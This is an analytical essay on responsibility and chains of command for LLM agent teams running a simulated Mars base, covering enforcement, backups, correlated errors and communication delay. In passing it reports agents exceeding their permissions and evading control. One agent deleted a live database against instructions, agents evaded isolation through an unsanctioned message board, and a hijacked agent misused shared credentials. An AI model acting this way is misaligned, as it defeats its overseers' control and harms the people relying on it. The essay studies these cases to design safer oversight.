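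The alternative is to keep the procedure and change the notion of responsibility. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) ask who could have made sure that somebody would be responsible. If no one reviews a conference paper because the committee's chair never assigned a reviewer, the chair is responsible for the gap. On Ring B, the lead could have made sure that somebody would be responsible, because every outcome that follows a proposal has at least one responsible agent. Jiang and Naumov show that if n agents each act once, in a fixed order, repeating this question at most n times always finds someone responsible.

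In *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023), an agent "sees to" an outcome if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and made the move that ruled out the last alternative. Shi's example is a clemency petition in Montana, which needed the support of a board and then of the governor. A board that rejects the petition could not have freed the prisoner alone, but it does see to it that the prisoner stays in prison. Likewise, a lead who says nothing sees to it that Ring B stays open.

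Responsibility can also be divided among agents. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) calculates each agent's share with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what the agent adds to every possible group of the others. In the paper's example, two cars meet at a snowy junction and neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have had an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance. The first car's share of the responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

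Under the formula, the silent lead's share of responsibility depends on what the other two would have done. If the safety officer would have approved, the lead bears all of it. If the officer would have vetoed and the commander would have upheld the veto, the lead bears two-thirds and the others one-sixth each. An investigator could perhaps estimate what software agents would have done by rerunning them, but could not do this for people. Shi also objects to holding people responsible for plans they never had a chance to carry out.

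### Is an independent veto worth the price?

Choosing a leader for each phase of an emergency and letting that leader decide alone is an elected dictatorship. Leadership in Wang's simulated base depends on the phase in broadly this way. But the leader is solely responsible only if nobody else could have settled the matter. A commander who could have kept the decision but handed it to the life-support lead shares responsibility for whatever the lead does.

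Suppose the safety officer has a veto that nobody can override. If the lead isolates the ring with the officer's consent, both are responsible. If the officer blocks the isolation, the officer alone is responsible for the open ring. If the lead proposes nothing, there is again a responsibility gap. Several American colonies made laws this way, with an assembly passing bills that the English king could veto. By the two-agent theorem, some shared responsibility is unavoidable here because neither the lead nor the officer can force both outcomes.

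NASA has had good reason to accept that drawback. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *CAIB recommendations* (2003) called for an independent engineering authority in charge of technical requirements and all waivers to them. According to Spaceflight Now, only this authority was to grant waivers, and NASA headquarters was to fund it directly. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal. NASA put the authority in the Chief Engineer's office, outside the shuttle programme's management chain, according to a task group's report on SpaceRef.

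When a flight needs a waiver, one body decides whether to relax the limit and another decides whether to fly. At least two people could therefore have stopped the flight, and responsibility for it is shared. Each decision still has its own owner, whom an investigator can ask for reasons.

US rules for offshore oil and gas work, published in the online code of federal regulations (eCFR), divide decisions in a similar way. Anyone on a facility may stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal, and the others must comply at once. Work resumes only when one named person with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger is over, and that decision must be recorded in writing. Everyone must know who this person is at all times, including when the authority passes to someone else. If several facilities work together, one person holds this authority for the whole operation.

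Naumov and Tao warn that shared responsibility may lead to a circle of blame, or to bystanders who leave the problem to each other. Their theorems do not show that it will, because they count the people who had the power to prevent an outcome and do not model how those people behave. A second person with a veto may catch a mistake that the first one missed. But the peer reviewers in the sepsis experiment mostly failed to help, so a veto is useful only if its holder checks the decision.

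For Ring B, the value of a veto depends largely on which action it blocks. Stopping a drill usually makes an oil platform safer, but blocking the isolation of a leaking ring lets the leak continue, and the ring loses 2 kilopascals during a ten-minute argument. Blocking the reopening of the ring only causes delay, while reopening it too early could kill someone. An independent veto therefore seems well justified for reopening, and much less so for closing, where one person should be able to act and explain afterwards. If someone is still inside, closing may be just as irreversible, which is another reason for a written pressure limit.

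### What the trees leave out

The theorems on diffusion cover only procedures in which agents move one at a time and know every earlier move. In a majority vote by secret ballot, no single voter can be sure of preventing the result. Such a vote therefore avoids both diffusion and dictators, but it also leaves responsibility gaps, in which no voter is responsible for the result. A commander who could have decided alone but chooses to call such a vote remains responsible for the result.

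Whether a decision has exactly one owner can depend as much on the order in which people act as on who has a vote. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, imagine a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. The judges will disqualify the team unless a woman and a man wear the same colour. If all three dress independently, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann dresses first, either man can match her, so both share responsibility for a clash. If she dresses last, she alone is responsible. On a base, the person meant to own a decision should therefore act last, after seeing what the others have done.

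Checking a whole base by hand is much harder than checking three approvals. If 93 agents each made one yes-or-no choice, there would be about 10²⁸ combinations. Jiang and Naumov prove that testing whether a compactly described procedure has diffusion or gaps is at least as hard as any problem in NP, a class that includes many problems with no known fast solution.

A larger weakness is that the basic model ignores what people know. Suppose Alice holds out a long and a short straw and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. Bob could have picked the other straw, so by the basic definition he is responsible for the result. Naumov and Tao's companion paper therefore also requires that the agent knew how to prevent the outcome. Under this definition, there are still no gaps if every path has someone who can force either outcome and knows how, but there can also be no gaps when some path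 lacks such a person. In practice, a commander with the last word on Ring B also needs to know whether the technician is still inside.

Teams of LLM agents easily fail that test. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the orchestrator in such a team has nominal authority but sees little of how the other agents reason, while those agents control the work but lack the wider context. The tree would show a clear owner even though that owner lacks the information to decide well. The tree also ignores skill, since it counts a strategy even if the agent would never have found it.

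The philosophical basis is disputed too. Under the principle of alternative possibilities, being able to do otherwise is necessary for responsibility, but Naumov and Tao's definition makes it sufficient. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit him from behind, breaking his neck. He could have prevented the crash by driving on, but the lorry driver could not have prevented it because the lorry was too heavy to stop in time. In their model, the uncle alone is responsible. An accident investigator would also ask about the lorry's speed and distance.

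Others deny that the ability is necessary for responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) traces much of the modern attack on the principle to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose 1969 article gave the principle its usual wording. To apply his kind of counterexample to a base, suppose the lead shuts a hatch for bad reasons, but an automatic controller would have shut it a second later anyway. Under the model, the lead is not responsible because they could not have kept the hatch open, but most people would still want an explanation from them.

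The one responsible agent may be a machine. Naumov and Tao note that "responsibility gap" has a second meaning, in which the agent who would normally be responsible lacks moral agency, as AI systems often do. Making an LLM agent the sole decider for a leak gives the procedure one responsible agent but creates a gap in this second sense. A person who could reverse the agent's decision, whichever way it went, would become responsible instead if they had the time and information to use that power.

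In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) prove that no scheme for assigning individual responsibility can meet four basic requirements once AI agents are autonomous enough and people and agents influence each other in a loop. The requirements are that responsible agents contributed to the outcome, that nobody bears more responsibility than they could foresee, that at least one agent bears a real share, and that the shares add up to the whole. Autonomy here combines how often an agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Simulations of 3,000 artificial groups matched the theorem, but they test the mathematics rather than real teams. The proof also assumes a particular form for how agents choose their actions.

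More auditing would not remove the conflict as long as the agents' autonomy stays the same. A base could reduce that autonomy, or it could drop the foreseeability requirement and appoint someone who agrees in advance to answer for whatever the agents do. The second option always produces an owner, but it may also create what researchers call a moral crumple zone, where a human operator is blamed for a failure they could not have prevented.

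## How is a chain of command built into agent software?

A rule about who may isolate Ring B does little good if an agent can ignore it. Wang builds the chain of command in *Agent Mars* into the program that runs the simulation. That program controls how messages travel between agents, who leads, and who operates each machine.

### Seven layers, 93 agents

The 93 agents fall into seven layers. A language model plays the 71 that represent human posts, from the commander to an algae specialist. The other 22 are equipment controllers, which Wang calls assets.

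| Layer | Agents | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and governance | 4 | Commander, operations director, safety and ethics officer, Earth liaison |
| Mission operations | 16 | Work outside the base, communications, logistics |
| Civics and wellbeing | 11 | Doctors, nurses, a psychology officer |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Life support, power, agriculture, maintenance, production from local materials |
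| Science and exploration | 10 | Geology, biology, environment, laboratory |
| Data and AI | 5 | Robot autonomy, mapping, computer models of the base, data platform |
| Assets | 22 | Habitat controllers, airlock, spacesuits, rovers, reactor, greenhouse and others |

Orders run from command to operations, from operations to the specialist teams, and from the teams to the equipment. A higher layer does not automatically command a lower one. For example, a nurse can't give orders to a geologist, even though nursing sits two layers above geology.

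Every asset has a named primary operator and a named backup, both human posts, so it is clear who is responsible for a machine when it malfunctions. For example, the reactor engineer runs the reactor, and the engineer who distributes power around the base is the backup. A suit engineer looks after the spacesuits, with a field nurse as backup.

This doesn't settle the argument over the hatch in Ring B, because the machines involved in the leak have different operators. A life-support engineer operates the habitat controllers, and the head of work outside the base operates the airlock. The machines still need a way to communicate and someone to decide when they disagree.

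### The path of a message

Every message goes through a router, a program that checks the sender and recipient before delivering it. The router always allows messages along the chain of command. It can also allow messages through approved shortcuts, which are direct links between two groups that bypass the chain. Someone has to list each shortcut in advance, and the router logs its use.

Write H for the set of links in the chain of command and W for the list of approved shortcuts. The direct link from agent u to agent v is open if the pair (u, v) is in H. It is also open if u and v belong to different groups and the pair (group of u, group of v) is in W. The path rule is then:

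- If the direct link is open, the message travels u → v.
- If the direct link is closed, it travels u → h → v, where the hub h is Operations or Command.

Suppose a geochemist wants a rover to visit an outcrop and asks the mapping engineer in the AI group whether the rover can get there. Geology is not above AI in the chain of command, so the pair (geology, AI) is not in H. But the pair is in W, so the router delivers the question directly and logs it. If the experimenter had switched the shortcuts off, the question would have gone through a hub.

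The geochemist then asks the power team for extra electricity to run a drill. The pair (geology, power) is in neither H nor W, so the router sends the request to Operations, which passes it on. This takes two steps instead of one, but the person who balances the base's competing needs sees the request before the power team acts on it, and the log records both steps.

Each shortcut works in only one direction. Since (AI, geology) is not on the list, the mapping engineer's answer has to go back through a hub. Wang's default list has eleven entries. Nine lead to the AI group, and the other two run from geology to communications and to the laboratory. Together, the eleven entries open 191 direct links between individual agents, out of 4,970 possible one-way links among the 71 human posts.

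No shortcut leads out of the AI group, so no one can chain shortcuts together to reach the power team without going through the hub. But this also prevents the AI group from replying directly to the nine teams that can write to it directly. Adding a shortcut from AI to power would partly fix this, but geology could then reach power through AI in two permitted steps. A router that checks each message separately would allow both. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system whose checks follow such dependencies from one agent to the next.

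More worryingly, the list has no shortcut linking life support to maintenance, power or medicine, the teams that most need one another when Ring B leaks. Life support has to ask Operations to ask maintenance where the hole is. Wang acknowledges choosing the shortcuts by hand rather than deriving them from a hazard analysis, a systematic study of what could go wrong. A hazard analysis of the leak would probably have put a shortcut between life support and maintenance near the top of the list.

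The rule also applies regardless of what a message contains, so an order can travel along a shortcut as easily as a question can. Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, treats control and the flow of information as separate choices, because a team can have a strict order of authority and still let its members talk freely. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes a control graph, which lists who may delegate to whom, from a message graph, which lists who receives what. Wang's path rule covers only messages. To keep geology from giving the AI group orders, the sender would also have to mark each message as a question, a report or a command, and the router would have to refuse commands on shortcuts.

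### What may the hub change?

With so few shortcuts, most traffic between teams passes through Operations or Command. Moore lists the usual objections to this arrangement. It has a single point of failure, and too much information from below can overwhelm a leader. A second hub helps with the single point of failure but not with the overload.

A hub may also distort what it forwards, particularly if it is an LLM agent that summarises. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using invented office tasks in which someone's approval was missing. One agent reviewed the task and correctly found that the work had to stop. A second step turned the finding into a summary, plan or note, and another agent chose an action based on that text, without seeing the original policy. The main experiment had 1,296 episodes across six model configurations.

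When the note carried the finding intact, the last agent never took the forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, 97% of the notes no longer contained a binding stop, and the last agent took the forbidden action in 32% of episodes. With notes in which responsibility for the problem was deferred, that rose to 61%. The notes often still included the fact that approval was missing, but as a caveat. The experimenters had told the last agent that caveats do not block action, so these rates would probably be lower for an agent with more cautious instructions.

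Sun and colleagues repaired 64 damaged notes by adding four fields, which stated that the action must stop, what would lift the stop, who could lift it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85% to zero. It was 7% when only the first field, the stop label, was missing.

A hub on a base should therefore pass such fields on unchanged and add any comments alongside them. For Ring B, the fields might read: do not repressurise; wait until maintenance confirms the patch; only the life-support lead may lift this ban; use the other ring's air loop until then.

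### One commander or a leader for each phase

Wang offers two ways of choosing a leader. Under single leadership, the commander always leads. Under functional leadership, the operations director leads daily work, geology or biology leads a science campaign, and the commander leads emergencies and everything else. Whoever leads sets the agenda, gives directions and settles what the others leave undecided.

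Changing leaders can shorten communication and put a specialist in charge. A geologist leading a rover traverse knows more about rocks than the commander and can ask the mapping engineer directly, while the commander might need several more messages to reach the same people.

It is hard to decide which phase the base is in. The leadership rule puts the commander in charge of emergencies, but Wang's script for the leak puts life support in the lead. The commander therefore decides about the hatch if a slow leak counts as an emergency, and the life-support lead decides if it counts as an infrastructure problem with its own script. A crew could lose several minutes settling this while the pressure fell.

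In the simulation, the experimenter sets the scenario before the run starts. On a base, someone would have to declare the phase during the event, and that declaration would determine who owns the decision. The declaration therefore needs an owner and an entry in the audit trail as much as the decision about the hatch does. A single permanent commander avoids this problem but is often further from the work.

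### When the operator drops out

An operator may be asleep, ill, outside in a suit or out of radio contact. Handover then transfers control of the asset to the backup. For asset a, Wang's rule chooses the controller c(a) like this:

- c(a) is the primary operator, if available.
- c(a) is the backup, if the primary operator is unavailable and the backup is available.
- c(a) is nobody, if both are unavailable.

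Suppose an asset's primary operator is unavailable with probability p₁ and its backup is independently unavailable with probability p₂. The asset then has a controller with probability 1 − p₁p₂. If every operator is unavailable with probability p and the base has N assets, the expected number of handovers is Np(1 − p) and the expected number of assets with no controller is Np².

With 22 assets and an outage rate of 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the expected number of handovers at any given check is 22 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 1.05. The expected number of assets with no controller is 22 × 0.05², or 0.055. Without backups, it would be 22 × 0.05, or 1.1, so the backups cut it by a factor of twenty.

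The smaller figure applies to a single moment. If a new set of random outages occurred every hour, independently of earlier ones, about 1.3 assets would lose both operators at some point during a day.

The rule also returns control to the primary operator as soon as they are available again. An operator with an intermittent radio link could repeatedly gain and lose control of the airlock, perhaps while someone was inside it. On a real base, the incoming operator should have to confirm each handover, and every machine should have a safe setting for when it has no operator.

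A backup doesn't protect against a bad order. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a framework for measuring who can do what in an agent system, distinguishes copying authority, which lets another agent do the same thing alone, from separating it, which requires two agents to act together. Wang's backups are copies, so the reactor's backup makes it more likely that someone can shut the reactor down in time, but it doesn't prevent a mistaken shutdown.

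### Do the operator and the backup fail separately?

The factor of twenty depends on independence, which Wang states as an assumption. The roster itself strains it.

One engineer, responsible for monitoring and automation, is the primary operator of all three habitat controllers (air and water circulation, cabin pressure, and alarms). Sharing an operator makes handovers happen together but doesn't change their expected number, because averages add up whether or not the events are linked. With separate operators, all three controllers would lose their primary operator at once in about 1 in 8,000 checks, but with a shared operator this happens in 1 in 20. Three different people then take over at the same moment, and there is a 14% chance that at least one of them is unavailable too.

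In communications, the engineer who runs the relay drone and the engineer who runs the relay satellite back each other up. Whenever the drone has no controller, the satellite has none either, so the base loses both links at once.

The operators' other jobs can matter as much as their names. The airlock's primary operator leads work outside the base, and its backup is the technician who repairs seals. During the leak, the primary may be outside looking for the crack and the backup inside Ring B with the patch, so neither of the two people who can run the airlock would be available when it is vital.

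A blackout could make every operator unavailable at once. Suppose each operator is still unavailable 5% of the time, but blackouts that cut off the whole base now account for one percentage point of that.

| Assumption about outages | Expected handovers | Expected assets with no controller |
|---|---|---|
| No backups | 0 | 1.1 |
| Backups, all outages independent | 1.05 | 0.055 |
| Backups, one-fifth of outages caused by base-wide blackouts | 0.84 | 0.26 |
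| Operator and backup always unavailable together | 0 | 1.1 |

The expected number of assets with no controller rises almost fivefold, though no individual has become less reliable. Even this average is misleading, because in one of every hundred checks all 22 assets have no controller. More backups of the same kind would not help in a blackout, but a local controller that works without the network might.

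### When both are present and both are wrong

Handover to the backup happens only when the operator is unavailable, so an operator who is available but mistaken keeps control. A crew could ask the backup for a second opinion, but on Wang's base the same language model produces both opinions.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested the value of such second opinions by measuring how strongly two agents' errors were correlated. They gave small open models questions with one right and one wrong answer, many about common misconceptions. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the correlation was 0.68 for two agents on the same model and 0.40 for two agents on different models.

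For N agents whose errors have correlation r, the effective number of independent agents is N / (1 + (N − 1)r). Ten agents on one model, with a correlation of 0.68, are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and ten on different models to about 2.2. Adding agents hardly helps because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.68, all 93 agents on Wang's base would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent agents.

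The same correlations can be applied to a backup. If the operator and backup are each wrong 5% of the time, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that the backup is also wrong when the operator is wrong is 0.05 + 0.95r. That is 5% if their errors are independent, 43% at a correlation of 0.40, and 70% at 0.68. Faults on a base differ from quiz questions, so the true correlation could be higher or lower, but it would have to be very low for a second opinion from the same model to work as the handover formula suggests.

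Using models from different companies only partly prevents shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer or with the same design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different developers, which suggests that better models will not solve the problem.

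*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even closer agreement in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes from such results that counting providers or model families may overstate a system's diversity.

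Some of the similarity between agents' errors comes from training. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after a stage that teaches it which answers people prefer. In a model with 70 billion parameters, that stage raised the error correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 and made the model more accurate. They also found that giving ten agents distinct roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a loss of accuracy. Wang's 93 different roles may therefore make the agents' errors somewhat more independent, even on one model. Wang also set the model to give its most predictable answers, which makes the experiments easier to repeat, but in Begin's tests less randomness made agents' errors more alike.

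Conformity of the kind that Shehata and Li observed can reduce independence further. Fadel et al. (2026) note in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* that interaction can make agents more alike than they were at the start. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how each new agent that repeats a wrong answer reinforces it. The crew should therefore ask for the backup's opinion about Ring B before the backup sees the operator's answer. Better still, the crew could give the backup a different sensor to read. Before appointing two agents as operator and backup, the crew could also run both through the same drills and count how often both fail the same one.

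### Rules in the router, not the prompt

A much easier way to build a chain of command is to write it into each agent's instructions, such as "You are a geologist. Do not contact the power team. Report to Operations." Many real systems work roughly like this. According to *L3M* (2026), an agent's authority comes only from its prompt in AutoGen and MetaGPT, two well-known frameworks for agent teams. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that five of the 14 policy layers it examined in commercial products relied on the model to obey written instructions.

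Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. One of her examples is an agent that deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Another is a router that is itself a language model with its rules in its prompt, so it could be persuaded to break them or make a mistake. Long lists of rules don't help much either. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that past a certain point, each new rule competes with the others for the model's attention.

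*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compares asking an agent to follow rules with enforcing them. The agent worked through an office project, such as choosing a supplier and placing an order. It had to do each step once, in order, and skip any the user had cancelled. The researchers kept the rules and tasks the same and changed only how the state of the project reached the agent.

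| What the agent had | Projects completed without any error |
|---|---|
| The conversation so far | 38% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% |
| A direct instruction at each turn | 84% |
| The instruction, plus a gate that refused forbidden steps | 98% |

These results come from one large model that did not reason before each turn. In one run, it noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step. When the model did reason first, direct instructions worked about as well as the gate. Capable agents may need enforcement less often, but enforcement would still be useful on a base for the rare case when an agent disobeys. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) adds that small fixed checks can make agents more successful as well as safer, because they block mistakes the agent couldn't have recovered from.

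Enforcement can also do harm. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, the gate had to determine from ordinary text whether it was time for an action. It was wrong often enough that a smaller model did worse with the gate than with the conversation alone.

This gives a fairly clear division for a base. The router can enforce rules that it can look up, such as whether (geology, power) is on the list of shortcuts and who the airlock's backup is. Whether a slow leak is an emergency is a judgement, and a program that enforced the wrong answer would keep the wrong leader in charge. Enforcement also makes a poor rule harder to escape. If the list omits (life support, maintenance), a strict router will delay every message between them.

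The router can enforce the path rule only if it can identify the real sender. The surrounding program should attach the sender's name, since an agent that fills in its own name could pose as the commander. Each agent also needs its own narrow credentials. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) built a system that followed common practice, in which the main agent passes one broad credential to all its helpers and the model's own reasoning decides what is permitted. A hijacked agent succeeded in all four attacks the researchers tried. *L3M* instead sets a ceiling on an agent's authority, and later changes can only lower it.

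Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested how well such a boundary holds when the agents behind it change. In their simulated mining settlement, a ledger checks every attempted action against the state of the world and accepts or refuses it. They damaged the agents' reasoning, reset agents in the middle of tasks, replaced them all with a language model and fed them false reports. The ledger still never accepted the same work twice or recorded unfinished work as finished. In each run with trusting agents, one false report led to about 900 useless actions, and the ledger refused every resulting attempt, 5,455 in all. The boundary protected the record but did not prevent wasted time, which on a base might mean agents looking for a leak in the wrong ring.

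Marsden and colleagues did not test the ledger against a capable agent trying to get around it. The evaluation group METR (2026) found that in July 2026, real agents got around their intended isolation from one another by communicating on an unsanctioned message board. A router can enforce rules only on the messages that pass through it, so the base would have to close or log every other channel.

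*Agent Mars* itself has two openings of this kind. Wang's default settings give agents a shared memory, through which information can spread without following the path rule. The safety officer's rejection is also weaker than a veto. Wang counts a violation when an agent carries out a step that the officer has explicitly rejected, which implies that the software records the step but does not stop it. In the simulation, this adds one to a failure count. On a base, if the rejected step was reopening Ring B, recording the violation would not protect anyone who had already gone in.

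## What happens when messages are late, lost or restricted?

Even with a sound chain of command, a message on Mars may fail to reach the right person in time, for three reasons. First, distance delays all communication between Mars and Earth, and the Sun cuts the link for days at a time, which no one on the base can change. Second, a message may get lost or damaged on the way, and the sender can repeat it only if someone notices. Third, the base's designers may have closed the channel on purpose, as when Wang's router blocks messages between geology and power, though they could reopen it.

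A delayed message can have the same effect as a lost one if the software stops waiting for it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disrupted the messages between LLM agents. When they added a fixed delay to the network, the message arrived late in 58% of runs and the exchange timed out in the other 42%. Software at a Mars base that gives up after a minute would treat every answer from Earth as lost. If it then repeated its request, the recipient might carry out the same command twice.

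### Which failures cannot wait for Earth?

Earth can make a decision only if 2d + a + e < T, where d is the one-way delay, a is the time controllers need to find an answer, e is the time the crew needs to carry it out, and T is the time between the first alarm and serious harm.

Suppose the crew must seal Ring B before its pressure falls by 10 kilopascals, which takes 50 minutes. At a one-way delay of 22 minutes, a message to Earth and its reply take 44 minutes, leaving six for the controllers and the crew together. When Mars is closest to Earth, the one-way delay is about three minutes, so they would have 44 minutes to deal with the same leak. It seems safer to keep this decision on the base all year, because a rule that shifted it between Earth and the crew as the planets moved would risk confusion in an emergency.

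Real emergencies have left even less time. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) examines how anomalies from Apollo and the International Space Station would have gone with a longer delay. During Apollo 13, controllers believed that a fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module as a lifeboat and save the navigation data. The normal procedure for the data transfer took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened it as they went, while one person on the radio answered three astronauts. With a 22-minute delay, a question the crew asked at the start of those 18 minutes would have reached Earth after the power was expected to run out.

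The space station's 2013 cooling failure required both an urgent response and a long repair. A pump shut itself down, and critical systems were in danger of overheating because the second cooling loop could not fully replace the first. A controller began restarting the pump at once, while others worked out which systems to switch off. Half an hour later they realised the loop was still too cold and began testing a valve. The full repair took 12 days of round-the-clock work and a spacewalk to replace the pump module.

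On the way to Mars, the crew would have to handle the urgent work alone. Parisi and colleagues imagine one person restarting the pump, a second checking each step, and the other two sorting through about 30 alarms and choosing what to switch off. Controllers would not send commands without knowing the vehicle's current state, but they could still help with the diagnosis and the repair plan. With only two people on the surface, as in the mission plan described earlier, restarting the pump and checking the steps would occupy both of them.

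These cases suggest that someone on site must have the authority to isolate a ring, stop and restart equipment, decide which systems lose power or cooling, and shorten a written procedure that takes too long. Earth can keep the decisions that come later. Parisi and colleagues sketch how this authority would shift as the round-trip delay grows.

| Round-trip delay | What moves from the ground to the crew |
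|---|---|
| About 3 seconds | Piloting and other work that needs direct control by hand |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Catching the crew's mistakes as they happen |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Some urgent decisions |
| About 10 minutes | All immediate operations, including the first response to unforeseen failures |

Every row after the first is an estimate, because no crewed mission has flown with a communication delay longer than Apollo's for long enough to supply the same kind of data.

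Mission Control staff disagree about how the crew should use this authority. For *Leading Autonomous Component Teams in Multiteam Systems*, Bauer, Carter and Landon interviewed 31 current and former members. About half wanted more automation on board, but others preferred to train the crew and trust its judgement. One objected that engineers design automatic responses for the failures they expect, but real failures look different. Another imagined the crew making the system safe and Earth then sending a complete recovery plan in one package, so that no conversation would be needed.

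### What delay does to people

The most realistic experiment on these questions took place at NASA's Johnson Space Center in 2012. Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues had four crews work through a two-hour schedule in a mock spacecraft (*Autonomous Mission Operations*). An astronaut who had flown in space led each four-person crew, and a team of eight controllers supported them. Some runs were uneventful, and others included failures of the water and power systems or a medical emergency.

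The experiment used one-way delays of 1.2, 5, 50 and 300 seconds. Frank and colleagues set aside the results for the two shortest delays because the effects of delay could not be separated from those of differences in training. The remaining comparison, between 50 and 300 seconds, cannot show the effect of the first 50 seconds of delay.

At each of these delays, the crews did five runs with tools like those on the space station, talking to the ground by voice and reading procedures from static documents. They then did five more with new tools, including text messages, a procedure display that both the crew and the ground could see, and software that diagnosed electrical faults and recommended what to do.

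As the delay grew from 50 seconds to five minutes, the crews' average workload rose from 3.25 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale with the old tools but did not rise with the new ones. Both crews and controllers found coordination harder at the longer delay and easier with the new tools. Yet the crews finished only about one task fewer at five minutes than at 50 seconds, with either set of tools.

The crew members' comments help explain the extra work. While waiting for an answer, they started something else and lost their place in the first procedure. They had to write down what they had said in case Earth asked for it again several minutes later. Text messages made these notes unnecessary, and the shared display let controllers see the crew's progress without asking. One crew member had already completed the procedure recommended by the software when the ground confirmed it. The crew had in effect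 made the decision, so an audit trail that named the ground as its owner would have been wrong.

Practice could explain part of the improvement with the new tools, because the same crews always used them second, on the same combinations of delay and scenario. Participants rated the simulation's realism at only 3.1 out of 5 and usually had attention to spare, so Frank and colleagues think delay would do more harm on a real spacecraft, where the systems are more complex.

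A second experiment studied a multiteam system, in which teams have their own tasks but depend on one another to reach a shared goal. In *Organizing for Mars*, Lungeanu, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues asked groups of twelve to design a well on Mars that would supply as many people as possible with clean water. Each group had four specialist teams, for geology, engineering, robotics and human factors. Each team had one member in HERA, NASA's isolation habitat in Houston, and two in a university laboratory. Communication between the habitat and the laboratory had no delay in 14 of the 26 sessions, a 60-second delay in nine and a 180-second delay in three.

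Groups with a delay scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on average, which is a small difference for so few sessions. Their members also stayed longer on each task before switching, 91 seconds instead of 76.

About every ten minutes, Lungeanu and colleagues asked each of the twelve people which of the others had been valuable sources of information. The participants named about 25 of the 132 possible links. In the sessions with a delay, each extra link was associated with a score 0.10 standard deviations higher. Without a delay, the estimate was 0.05 and not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that dense information networks help under delay but not in real time.

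I don't think the data support that contrast. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, so a gap of 0.05 between them could easily be chance. A safer conclusion is that groups with more useful connections tended to do better overall. That doesn't mean a base should open every channel. The study counted a link when one person found another useful, but an open channel may connect two people who have nothing useful to tell each other.

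### Looking at the same problem at the same time

Carter, Lungeanu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collective Attention in Virtual Teams* (*Personnel Psychology*) that delay hurts teams by disrupting collective attention, in which team members focus on the same thing at the same time. Their work is part of Project FUSION, a NASA-funded study of teamwork between a Mars crew and Earth. Their explanation fits the comments from the 2012 experiment that by the time Earth answered a question, the person who had asked it was often busy with something else.

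*NASA-backed study reveals key to teamwork under pressure* (Tekip, 2026) describes their first study, which followed HERA crews while volunteers at Michigan State University played Mission Control. Loss of collective attention statistically accounted for the link between delay and poorer performance, and experience with the task weakened the effect. Loss of attention is therefore a plausible cause of the poorer performance, but a team may also lose collective attention because it is already doing badly.

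The second study used a computer model of how attention spreads through a team. In the model, teams kept their attention together best when they combined experience with simple messages and shared leadership. The case for simple messages and shared leadership therefore depends partly on how well the model represents people.

A team can share leadership and still give each decision one owner. For example, a life-support engineer could direct everyone's attention to Ring B and lead the discussion while the commander kept the final decision on the hatch. To direct attention, the engineer needs others to respond, because an alarm that everyone receives but ignores is as useless as one that is lost. Kokshagina, Santolini and Riedl (2026), in *The Attention-Directing Ability of Teams*, find that teams differ in how well their members' signals get such a response.

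All these tasks lasted two hours or less, so we can learn little from them about how people adapt to delay over a long stay. NASA has now run much longer simulations. In a recent one, four volunteers spent 378 days in a simulated Mars habitat without real-time calls to family and friends (Loggins, 2026, *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*).

### Neighbours who could talk only through Innsbruck

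In October 2021, a crew of six lived in a habitat in Israel's Negev desert for the AMADEE-20 mission. A support team worked nearby, but the rules required every message between the two groups to go through a control centre in Innsbruck, Austria, with a simulated delay of ten minutes each way. News from the crew therefore took at least twenty minutes to reach the support team.

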